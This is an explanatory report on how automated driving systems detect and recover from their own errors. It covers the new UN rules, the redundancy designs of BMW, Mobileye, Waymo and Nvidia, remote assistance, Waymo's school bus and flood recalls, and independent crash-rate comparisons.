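On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, including driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One part of the package, UN Regulation No. 185, could enter into force at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months.

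*The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software supplier AUTOCRYPT, summarises the fallback requirements. The rules distinguish vehicles that need a person as fallback from those that do not. If a person is needed, the system must check that they are ready before it hands over control. If nobody is available or the person does not respond, the vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition" by itself. This term replaces "minimal risk condition".

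The new rules rely less on fixed limits. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that a co-chair of the drafting group told a meeting in March that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. This gives manufacturers more freedom to adapt the fallback to a robotaxi or a bus, for which a ten-second request to a driver makes no sense, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to compare two vehicles.

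Some questions about fallback were still open shortly before the vote. An April proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) recommended deleting an explanation because the drafting group had not fully explored how fallback would differ between vehicles with and without a fallback user. That month, SAE's *ADS* (2026) pointed out a gap in the reporting rules. Manufacturers would have to report a vehicle that failed to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. A car that stopped just beyond a blind bend would therefore not be reported as a failed fallback. The version adopted in June contains further changes to the fallback requirements, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

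## Published designs of production and robotaxi systems

The new UN rules let manufacturers decide how a car detects its own errors and which part of it then takes over. BMW, Mobileye, Waymo and Nvidia have all described designs that include a way to check or replace the output of the main driving function, but they differ in how separate it is from that function. BMW and Mobileye process different sensors separately. Waymo combines its sensor data in one network and checks the resulting trajectory, and Nvidia runs a conventional driving program beside a learned one.

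### BMW's Personal Pilot L3

Personal Pilot L3 drives a BMW 7 Series through motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver does something else. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) announced it as an option for customers in Germany that can also be used in the dark. According to the news site BMWBlog, the system does not work in roadworks, at toll plazas, in rain or in wintry conditions below 3 °C.

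Werling and colleagues explain their safety method with a simplified version of the design, in which three sensor channels vote on emergency braking. In the system BMW sold, a comfort channel drives the car using combined data from all sensors, while each individual sensor channel supplies a safety constraint, such as a minimum distance to an obstacle in the lane. If the car's current state violates two or more of these constraints, the system switches to a safe fallback trajectory.

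Suppose the comfort channel fails to detect a broken-down car that blocks half the lane. The BMW holds its speed and the gap shrinks. Once both the lidar and the radar measure too short a gap, the BMW follows the fallback trajectory, even if the camera channel still reports an empty lane. If only the lidar detects the obstacle, the comfort channel stays in control. BMW's engineers can therefore tune the comfort channel for smooth driving and focus their safety evidence on the simpler checks.

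The three checks are less independent than the three sensors. In the simplified version, every channel uses the same lane estimate, which comes from the camera, map data and satellite positioning. If that estimate is half a lane off, all three channels may detect the broken-down car correctly and still place it in the next lane. Werling and colleagues leave errors in the lane estimate out of their example for simplicity, noting that the estimate has its own redundancy.

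In BMW's example, each of the three redundant sensor channels must be developed as rigorously as the whole function, to ASIL B. ISO 26262 permits a lower ASIL for a redundant channel only if that channel fulfils the original safety requirement by itself, and a sensor channel that sometimes misses an obstacle does not.

BMW describes a different fallback for extreme weather and broken components. The car asks the driver to take over or carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre. In the paper's example of a traffic-jam system, this manoeuvre is a controlled stop in the current lane.

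The narrow ODD is also a safety measure. With a half-second delay and braking at 5 m/s², a car needs 36 m to stop from 60 km/h but 148 m from 130 km/h, so sensors used only in traffic jams need about a quarter of the range. Excluding rain removes one of the conditions most likely to affect several sensors at once. In another of their examples, Werling and colleagues drop automatic lane changes from a planned product because the required failure rate looks unattainable with the intended sensors.

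BMW no longer offers the system in the 7 Series. In March 2026, it confirmed that the facelifted model would not have it because demand was too low to make a profit, BMWBlog reports. The option cost €5,110 in Germany. Its replacement is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. It costs €1,450 in BMW's iX3. Mercedes-Benz, the only other manufacturer with a Level 3 option in Germany, had already backed away from Level 3 with the revised S-Class, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.

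### Mobileye's camera channel and radar-lidar channel

Mobileye plans a similar separation of sensors in two systems, which its annual report for 2025 lists among the products it expects to deploy. Chauffeur is for private cars whose drivers may look away, for example on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Drive is for robotaxis, buses and delivery vehicles. More than 100 driverless versions of Volkswagen's ID. Buzz van with Drive are taking part in pilot projects, according to TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*.

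Mobileye's most advanced driver-assistance product already on the market, SuperVision, has 11 cameras and optional radar, and the driver has to pay attention throughout. The company had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems by the end of 2025. Their record on the road provides little evidence about the two-channel design, because they do not need a second sensing channel and the driver is the fallback.

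Chauffeur's first channel uses cameras all around the car, and its second uses radars all around and a forward-facing lidar. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* explains that each channel builds its own world model and that the company filters each model through RSS. When a car has both channels, the camera channel is the main one and the radar and lidar channel is the back-up.

Mobileye ran two fleets of development cars, one with only cameras and one with only radar and lidar, to check that each channel can drive alone. This is a demanding test of each channel, but it cannot measure how often both would miss the same pedestrian, because the two fleets do not encounter the same pedestrian at the same moment.

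The computing hardware is also partly separate. One circuit board has two chips for camera perception and mapping. A second board has one chip that handles radar and lidar perception and runs the software that combines the channels. If the second board failed, the car would presumably lose radar and lidar perception as well as its usual way of combining the channels, so the first board would need to be able to end the trip by itself.

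Arbitration follows the primary/guardian/fallback pattern, in which the guardian selects the output the car uses. *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, by Mobileye's chief executive, Shashua, and chief technology officer, Shalev-Schwartz, describes a majority vote of camera, radar and lidar for yes-or-no questions, such as whether to brake for the vehicle ahead.

Chauffeur can take such a vote only in front of the car, because its lidar does not cover the sides or rear. In those directions, two sensor types have to fill three roles. If the primary and the guardian both depended on cameras there, low sun could cause an error in the primary and also prevent the guardian from detecting it.

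If the three parts each fail once in 1,000 cases, independently of each other, the combined failure probability is about 3 in a million. Mobileye says its imaging radar, which produces a much denser picture than ordinary car radar, has "almost fully independent failure modes" from the camera. The word "almost" matters a great deal, because if 5% of one part's failures coincided with a failure of a second part, the combined failure probability would be at least 50 in a million.

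Chauffeur is meant to stop at the roadside if it leaves its ODD and the driver does not respond. Drive has no driver, so it performs the minimal risk manoeuvre when needed and can contact a remote operator for decisions such as choosing another route.

### Waymo's fused sensors and validation layer

Waymo operates robotaxis without anyone at the wheel, so its car has to handle every urgent error by itself. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three main learned parts:

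- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and produces objects and other descriptions of the scene.
- A vision-language model, which Waymo trained with the help of Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is on fire ahead, for example, the lane may be physically clear, but this model can prompt the car to turn around.
- A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate trajectories.

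Waymo's vision-language model is too slow to control the car directly, so it supplies hints while the encoder supports fast reactions. Waymo trains models that are too large for a vehicle, then trains smaller ones to imitate them. The smaller models drive the car, so they are the ones whose test results matter.

In Waymo's system, a separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, 2026) explains that this layer applies physical limits and traffic laws, and calls it a "hard backstop" against a path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer uses AI, including techniques from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and penalties. This may help it judge situations that fixed rules handle badly, but it also means that Waymo cannot verify the whole layer as the Simplex architecture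 requires, and that the layer has residual errors of its own.

Waymo does not say in either post whether the validation layer has its own perception. The earlier post suggests that the layer uses at least some of the main system's results, because the decoder also produces signals for validating trajectories, and Waymo says that explicit objects in the model make validation easier. If the layer relies on the encoder's objects, it can catch a plan that runs a red light the car has recognised, but not one that fails to avoid a pedestrian the encoder missed. Waymo also does not say whether the car switches to another trajectory, brakes in its lane, pulls over or does something else after the layer rejects a trajectory.

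Waymo's three sensor types therefore protect the car differently from Mobileye's. If fog degrades the camera image, the encoder can rely more on radar. But if the encoder processes a scene incorrectly, the published description includes no second perception channel that could reveal the error.

Outside the car, Waymo uses a simulator to train and test the driver, and a program called the Critic to find poor driving in simulations and in recordings from the road. Engineers correct the behaviour, test the new version in the simulator and release it after a safety review. Waymo derives the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same foundation model. It presents this as a strength because improving the model benefits all three, but the shared model could also be a common cause of failure. For example, if it represents people in wheelchairs poorly, the driver may misjudge them, the simulator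 may generate them unrealistically and the Critic may fail to flag the mistake. Waymo also uses human reviewers and feedback from riders and residents, which can catch errors that the Critic misses.

### Nvidia's two stacks in Mercedes-Benz cars

Nvidia's DRIVE AV software, which it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs two driving programs in parallel. According to Nvidia, an end-to-end network does the core driving, and a "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and limits. In the CLA, DRIVE AV is a Level 2 system that can assist on a whole trip through a city, so the driver remains the fallback for anything both programs miss.

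The arrangement is meant to keep the natural driving style a network learns from data, while a more predictable program prevents dangerous actions. According to Nvidia, the redundancy covers sensing, planning and execution, and the car's hardware platform includes different types of sensor. If the conventional stack has its own perception, it can catch objects the network missed as well as bad plans.

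Nvidia's description of the CLA does not explain which program prevails when the two disagree. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of the complete stack. The name suggests an arbiter but does not show whether it picks one of two complete trajectories, limits the network's commands or triggers emergency braking.

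The same list includes Alpamayo, a 10-billion-parameter model that reasons step by step about unusual situations. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* explains that it serves as a teacher from which developers derive smaller models for the vehicle. Nvidia does not intend the cars to run Alpamayo itself.

Nvidia calls the version for the new Mercedes-Benz S-Class "L4-ready", meaning that the companies could build a Level 4 system on this design. At Level 4, the two stacks would have to detect their own errors and bring the car to a safe stop, whereas the CLA can still rely on its driver for both tasks.

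*SafetyNet* tested such a pairing in simulation. The rule-based fallback layer prevented most of the learned planner's collisions and reduced near misses by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%. It intervened mostly when the learned trajectory went off the drivable surface, touched an obstacle or another road user's predicted path, left too small a gap or required overly abrupt steering. One flaw in the system appeared only when the car was close to the dividing line and an oncoming vehicle suddenly changed speed. These results give some idea of what such a pairing can achieve, but they come from a different system and do not show how well Nvidia's works.

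### Does a car need a second type of sensor?

Tesla has taken the opposite approach to Mobileye and Waymo. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz classify its system as camera-only and end-to-end. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, confirmed at a conference that the system is end-to-end. He explained that Tesla had used separate modules because they were easier to debug, but found it very difficult to write human values into code. Neither the competitor's classification nor Elluswamy's remarks establish whether Tesla's cars also contain a separate safety monitor.

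The main argument for a second sensor type is that it would fail independently of the first. Mobileye assumes this independence when it multiplies the two channels' probabilities of missing an object. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), co-written by Mobileye employees, can be used to estimate the benefit. Using recorded traffic on German motorways, it calculated that perception errors have to be rarer than 1 in 100,000 for a car to average a million hours between collisions.

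If this figure is the permitted probability of missing an object, a camera-only car has to meet it with a single channel. The next table shows how reliable each of two equal channels would have to be if detection by either were enough.

| Share of one channel's misses that the other also makes | Permitted misses per channel |
|---|---|
| No more than chance | 1 in 316 |
| 5% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
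| 100%, or one channel alone | 1 in 100,000 |

A second channel that shares half of the first one's misses can catch only the other half, and a developer might do better to spend the money on a better camera and more training data. Whether a second channel is worth adding therefore depends largely on how much the two channels' misses overlap.

How much sensors overlap in what they can detect also depends on the task. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* distinguishes redundant sensors, which can replace each other, from complementary ones, which fill each other's gaps. Camera and lidar can both detect a pedestrian, so they can be redundant for that task, but only the camera can recognise the colour of a traffic light. A car with a camera, a lidar and a radar may therefore have three sensors that can detect a lorry but only one that can recognise a red light.

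The opposing argument is that sensors can conflict. For example, the radar may report a stationary object under a bridge while the camera shows an open road. Shashua pointed out at the CES trade fair that letting any one of three sensors trigger braking triples the probability of unnecessary braking, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*. Removing the radar ends the conflict but leaves nothing to detect a lorry that the camera misses. The argument is stronger when one sensor raises so many false alarms that developers let the camera overrule it, because the additional sensor then costs money and uses computing power but adds little protection.

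Cost also matters to supporters of using several types of sensor. Mobileye is developing its own radar partly to reduce the number of expensive lidars. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) attributes BMW's decision to expensive technology that drivers could use in few situations. This shows that a carefully separated design can fail commercially, though the system's low speed limit and ban on use in rain probably also reduced demand. A robotaxi operator can spread the cost of sensors over many more hours of driving than a private owner can.

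A car can also lose much of the benefit of having several sensors during training. Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz illustrate this with an artificial task in which the correct answer is +1 or −1. Radar and lidar each give the answer directly, with a small error probability ε. The camera gives three values that each look random on their own but whose product is the answer, with the same error probability.

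If developers train one network per sensor and combine the outputs by voting, the error falls to the order of ε². A single network that receives all the data soon learns to copy the radar and lidar. Its output is then correct in almost every example, so training provides little signal for learning the harder camera task. Its error stays near ε for about 1/ε times as long as the camera network alone would need for training, or about 1,000 times as long if ε is 1 in 1,000.

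The result is an argument against merging data from all sensors in one network, as Waymo's encoder does. But Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz constructed the task so that the camera would be hard to learn from, and their company sells a system that processes the sensors separately. A company with a billion training examples would still have a million in which the easier sensors fail, and the network could learn to use the camera from those. Waymo should test for the weakness the theorem identifies, for instance by measuring how well the encoder works when one sensor's data are missing.

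### Should a separate checker supervise a learned driver?

A network that imitates people learns what they usually do. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give the example of a stop sign, where most drivers slow down without stopping completely. Full stops are therefore rare in the training data, and better imitation can make the car break the law more consistently. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) to separate correct from incorrect driving. A company can also change the training, for example by rewarding full stops in a simulator, but that does not guarantee a stop at every sign.

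Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's on-board software, gave another reason in an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". A larger driving network may make fewer errors, but a checker can catch some of those that remain.

Elluswamy's remark suggests that the rules are hard to write. When a delivery van blocks the lane, a person may briefly cross a solid line to pass it. A checker that forbids this leaves the car waiting behind the van. Allowing it requires defining when an exception is justified, and each exception adds code that can be wrong. Similarly, the fallback layer in *SafetyNet* made the car overly passive more often. Waymo also complains that a system with many specialised modules becomes unmaintainable. It has moved to fewer, larger models but kept the validation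 layer.

A rule checker and a second type of sensor deal with different errors. In a camera-only car, a rule checker such as RSS could reject a dangerous overtaking manoeuvre, but it could not find a motorcycle that the camera missed. A car whose radar detects the motorcycle can still plan to pull out in front of it. An argument against one of these measures is therefore not a reason to leave the other out of a driverless car.

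### The four designs compared

A published description shows what engineers intended. To judge how well the system works, an outsider would also need figures such as the number of dangerous trajectories the checker approved.

| | BMW Personal Pilot L3 | Mobileye Chauffeur | Waymo | Nvidia DRIVE AV in the Mercedes-Benz CLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Level 3 in traffic jams; no longer offered in the 7 Series | Private cars with a driver who may look away; planned | Robotaxis without a driver; in service | Level 2, with an attentive driver |
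| Channels | Comfort channel with all sensors, plus single-sensor checks | Camera channel; radar and lidar channel | One driver with fused sensors, plus a validation layer | Learned driver; conventional safety stack |
| What is separate | Sensor processing and training data of the checks | Sensors, world models and part of the computing | Validation of trajectories; separate perception not stated | Driving software; according to Nvidia, also sensing |
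| Who arbitrates | A fixed rule: two violated constraints | The guardian, or a majority for yes-or-no questions | The validation layer | Possibly the "policy and safety evaluator" |
| Fallback | Safe trajectory; for weather and component failures, the driver or an automatic stop | The fallback system's output; outside the ODD, the driver or a roadside stop | Automatic; manoeuvre not stated | The driver |

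## Fleet data and off-board measures: remote help, field monitoring and updates

A company that runs its own fleet can also limit AI errors from outside the car. Remote staff can respond when a car requests help during a trip. Engineers can search recordings from thousands of cars for new errors, then change the software or the maps, and the company can stop driving in certain places or weather. Remote help takes seconds and a software fix takes weeks or months, so neither can protect a pedestrian whom the car has just failed to detect. They help with problems that develop slowly and with errors that would otherwise recur.

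### How remote assistance works

In remote driving, a person steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle from a distance, whereas in remote assistance the person only gives information or advice and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. The truck developer Aurora replied in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that its staff cannot steer or brake a truck (Interiano, 2026). If nobody answers a truck's request for help, the truck has to reach safety by itself, for example by pulling off the freeway.

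Waymo's reply to the senator describes the usual sequence:

1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question. It remains in control while it waits.
2. The system passes the question to a free agent with certification for that type of request.
3. The agent answers or suggests a path, for instance around an obstacle.
4. The car compares the advice with its own view of the road and follows, delays or rejects it.
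5. The agent takes the next request, usually from a different car.

Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help themselves before an agent answers. It also has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but says it has used this only in training. Tesla says its staff may, as a last resort, drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, starting from a standstill.

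Remote help, like a takeover request at Level 3, depends on the car first detecting the difficulty. A car that misses a cyclist and registers no uncertainty will not request help.

### Staffing, request rates and response times

Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drives over four million miles a week. That is one agent for about every 43 cars, or for every 340 miles the fleet drives in an hour.

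These figures are a poor guide to how often the cars need help. If a request takes an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could be handling one request every three miles without a break, or one every 300 miles while sitting idle most of the time. All seven companies refused to disclose the actual rate, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator's staff argue that the public needs this rate to judge how autonomous the cars are. Waymo objects that the raw number is not informative because most requests resolve themselves. That is a reason to publish more informative figures, such as how often an agent's answer changed what the car did and how often the answer was wrong.

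An average ratio also doesn't show what happens in a mass outage, when many cars request help at once. Zoox says in its reply that it monitors how busy its agents are and takes robotaxis out of service if necessary.

The companies were more open about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
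| Waymo, US agents | 150 ms | Not published |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 ms | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not published | Not published |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey considers the longer delays a safety risk and cites research that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but it acknowledges that nobody has established a maximum safe delay for remote assistance. Waymo says the whole exchange, including the agent's thinking time, takes "a matter of seconds". At 50 km/h, a car travels 3.5 m in 250 ms and 69 m in five seconds, so faster networks would do little to make remote assistance useful in an emergency. If the car has already stopped, the quality of the agent's answer matters far more than reducing the delay by a tenth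 of a second.

### When the agent gives the wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, describes what followed in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

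The senator's staff ask whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether high latency was to blame. Waymo's agents in the Philippines hold local licences, but this agent worked in Novi, Michigan. A delay of a fraction of a second is also an unlikely explanation, because the car was stationary and the bus had its signals on. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

All the companies assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous remote advice. This protection is weakest when it is most needed, because a car requests help with a bus when it cannot classify the bus confidently. The car can still reject a path that leads into a cyclist it detects, but it has little basis for rejecting a wrong answer about the bus. In Austin, the car's cautious first reaction was correct, but the human answer overrode it.

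Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that a robotaxi and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination. On that view, a company should measure the remote assistants' error rate as it measures a detector's. It could also require a second assistant to confirm any answer that allows a car to pass a possible school bus. Both assistants would look at the same camera images, so their errors would not be independent, but waiting for the second answer does little harm when the car is stationary.

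### Finding new errors in a fleet

Field monitoring starts with a signal that something may have gone wrong, such as a collision, hard braking, a request for help or a complaint. Engineers look for similar cases in the fleet's recordings and estimate how often the error occurs and how dangerous it is. They can restrict the service immediately while they develop and test a correction. After releasing it, they have to check the recordings again to see whether the error has stopped.

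A large fleet encounters rare situations often. Waymo's cars drive about 6.4 million km a week, so they would encounter a situation that occurs once in 10 million km about every 11 days. But such a situation is hard to recognise among millions of uneventful kilometres. For example, if the software wrongly determines that the car may pass a school bus, the car brakes gently, drives on and records nothing unusual.

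The first public evidence of the school bus problem came from outside Waymo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 because of a media report about a Waymo that passed a bus in Atlanta on 22 September. In Austin, the evidence came from cameras on the buses. NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes, so those reports need not include violations without a collision.

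### School buses: testing the update loop

In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to file a recall with NHTSA, even if a software update can fix it without a workshop visit. Waymo filed one covering 3,067 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus could move off again before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm.

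| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 17 November | Waymo completes the software update on all affected cars |
| 20 November | The Austin school district counts 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them in November after software updates |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 19 December | A bus camera records another violation |
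| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Two more violations; an agent's wrong answer precedes the first |
| 25 March | Another violation in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

The district's letter reported the five November violations, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of them may have happened before the update had reached every car, but the later violations happened after it had. By late January, Waymo had received at least two dozen violations in Austin, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

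NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the remedy. The update therefore did not eliminate the problem, but the period after it was several times longer than the part of the school year before it, so the rate of incidents per encounter could have fallen even as the total grew. Waymo claims a "material improvement". Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) relays the company's statement that it has had no citations since March, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone detects it.

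Waymo has not said exactly how many school buses its cars met, only that they handle thousands of encounters a week. Suppose there are 5,000 encounters a week and, before an update, a car illegally passed the bus in one of every 5,000. To show with 95% confidence that the update made violations ten times rarer, Waymo would need about 150,000 encounters without a violation. That would take 30 weeks of school, and somebody would have to check each encounter.

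Waymo also says that it performs better around school buses than human drivers, who committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin before the district reduced the number. Waymo's cars committed two dozen in about five months, a rate of around 50 per ten-month school year, or about 0.5% of the earlier human total. The claim is true only if its cars accounted for more than 0.5% of the city's school bus encounters, or a larger share if they are compared with the later, lower human total.

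The update may have fallen short partly because the same violation can have more than one cause. The recall concerned cars that moved off too early. On 12 January, the car stayed put until an agent gave it wrong information, so a change to the car's own decision to move off would not have prevented the violation. Waymo's later recall, for cars entering freeway construction zones at speed, also involved two possible causes, and better detection of the zones would correct only one of them. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a car might fail to recognise the zone or give too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

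Updates are risky because one mistake reaches every car in the fleet. A company can limit this risk by installing a new version on a few cars first, but crashes are too rare to reveal a problem quickly. At 1.28 crashes per million miles, the rate in the study below, Waymo's whole fleet would have about five a week. In a trial on 5% of the cars, there would be about one a month, or two if the update had doubled the crash rate. Engineers therefore have to rely on more frequent signals, such as hard braking, and on replaying recorded drives with the new software.

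### Restricting the service: floods, smoke and school hours

Restricting when or where the cars operate reduces risk even if nobody yet knows why an error occurs. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off times until it had solved the problem. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. The district said Waymo refused. The restriction would have reduced the number of rides on school days, but it would have removed most of the risk immediately, whether the cause lay in the car or in the agents' answers.

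On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road in San Antonio, slowed down and drove in, and the water swept it away (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo restricted its service after the flood and recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too deeply flooded. The car had therefore detected the hazard but reacted too weakly. A second type of sensor would not have corrected that, but a monitor that forbids driving into detected floodwater might have.

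As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated the maps. All affected cars had this update by 20 April, the day of the incident. The final remedy was still in development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Water can remain on a road after the rain has stopped, so a weather restriction based on current rainfall alone would miss some floods.

In July 2026, Zoox recalled over a hundred vehicles that could fail to identify smoke, after one of them drove into an active emergency, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*. Smoke is hard to handle with redundant sensors because it can obscure the view of cameras and lidar at the same time, while radar largely penetrates it and may show a clear road. All three sensors could then work as designed without any of them identifying the smoke as a hazard. Until the software can identify smoke, an operator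 could keep its cars away from fires, but only after somebody has reported them.

### What disengagements show

Companies that test automated cars in California have to report disengagements, in which the automated driving ends and the human driver takes over. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021 and found functional insufficiencies five times as often as faults. This supports the emphasis on measures that do more than detect broken hardware.

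The exact ratio is less reliable because companies describe the causes in varying detail, and many descriptions are ambiguous. If every case belonged to one of the two groups and a fifth of the supposed insufficiencies were really faults, the ratio would fall from 5:1 to 2:1, and insufficiencies would still be more common.

Disengagement counts also do not measure how dangerous the cars were. A cautious driver takes over in many situations that the car would have handled, and an error that neither the driver nor the car notices is not recorded. A company can reduce its count by testing on easier roads. The 2021 data are also out of date, since they describe older software supervised by test drivers. A driverless car has nobody on board to disengage it, so the closest equivalent would be the rate of requests for remote assistance, which the companies keep secret.

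### How often Waymo's cars crash

The most detailed independent crash comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. It covers about 50 million driverless miles and 222 billion human-driven miles in the same areas. It excludes freeways, where Waymo did not yet drive without a human at the wheel.

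Waymo had to report even light contact, while human drivers often do not report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read each incident description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They kept 64 of Waymo's driverless crashes, including doubtful cases. This gives 1.28 crashes per million miles, which is 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Press accounts differ. Engadget, for example, gives "roughly 65 percent" and attributes it to last year.

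In the table, a rate ratio of 1 means that Waymo's cars crashed as often per mile as human drivers did.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11–0.32 |
| Waymo hit a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
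| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

The overall reduction is much too large to be due to chance, but the results for pedestrians and cyclists are inconclusive. The absence of fatal crashes is also inconclusive. Human drivers would average 1.1 involvements in a fatal crash over 50 million miles, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have none about a third of the time.

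Rear-end crashes provide some evidence on false alarms. If Waymo's cars often braked hard for phantom objects in traffic, other drivers should hit them from behind more often than they hit human-driven cars. Other drivers appear to hit Waymo's cars less often, though the confidence interval just includes no difference. Needless braking can also hurt people without a collision. Engadget, citing TechCrunch's analysis of workplace injury data, reports that sudden braking, often for phantom debris, was the most common cause of injury among people testing automated cars.

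Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. The San Francisco figure is based on 25 crashes, so the true reduction there could be between about 4% and 56%. Austin had two crashes, too few for a conclusion. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of about 67%, so the mix of cities does not explain the overall result.

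The researchers' judgment about which crashes to count matters more. They considered only 25 of the 64 crashes clearly reportable, and counting only these would make the reduction 88%. Counting all 372 driverless incidents in their sample would give a rate above the human one, but most of those were too minor for anyone to call the police. Counting 64 is a reasonable middle choice, and it fits the other data, since police involvement was most common in the crashes they had classified as reportable.

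Other differences are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and nobody has published mileage by speed limit. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, which lowers the number of people who could be injured. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a better rate than that average does not show that Waymo's cars drive as well as a careful person.

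In its reply to the senator, Waymo claims 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries over 127 million miles, but this is the company's own analysis of a different outcome. For other operators, even a basic crash rate cannot be calculated. Teoh and colleagues also identified 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, Waymo's former competitor, but had no published mileage from which to calculate a rate.

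### Why the crash rate does not show which measure worked

Very different combinations of detector and monitor can produce the same crash rate, as two invented cars show:

| | Car A | Car B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI errors per million miles | 10 | 2 |
| Share that the monitor and fallback prevent from causing a crash | 87% | 35% |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Crashes per million miles if the monitor stops working | 10 | 2 |

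Fleet data from clear weather would not distinguish car A from car B. If both operated in a foggy city where the monitor is ineffective, car A would crash five times as often as car B, even without counting the extra detector errors caused by fog.

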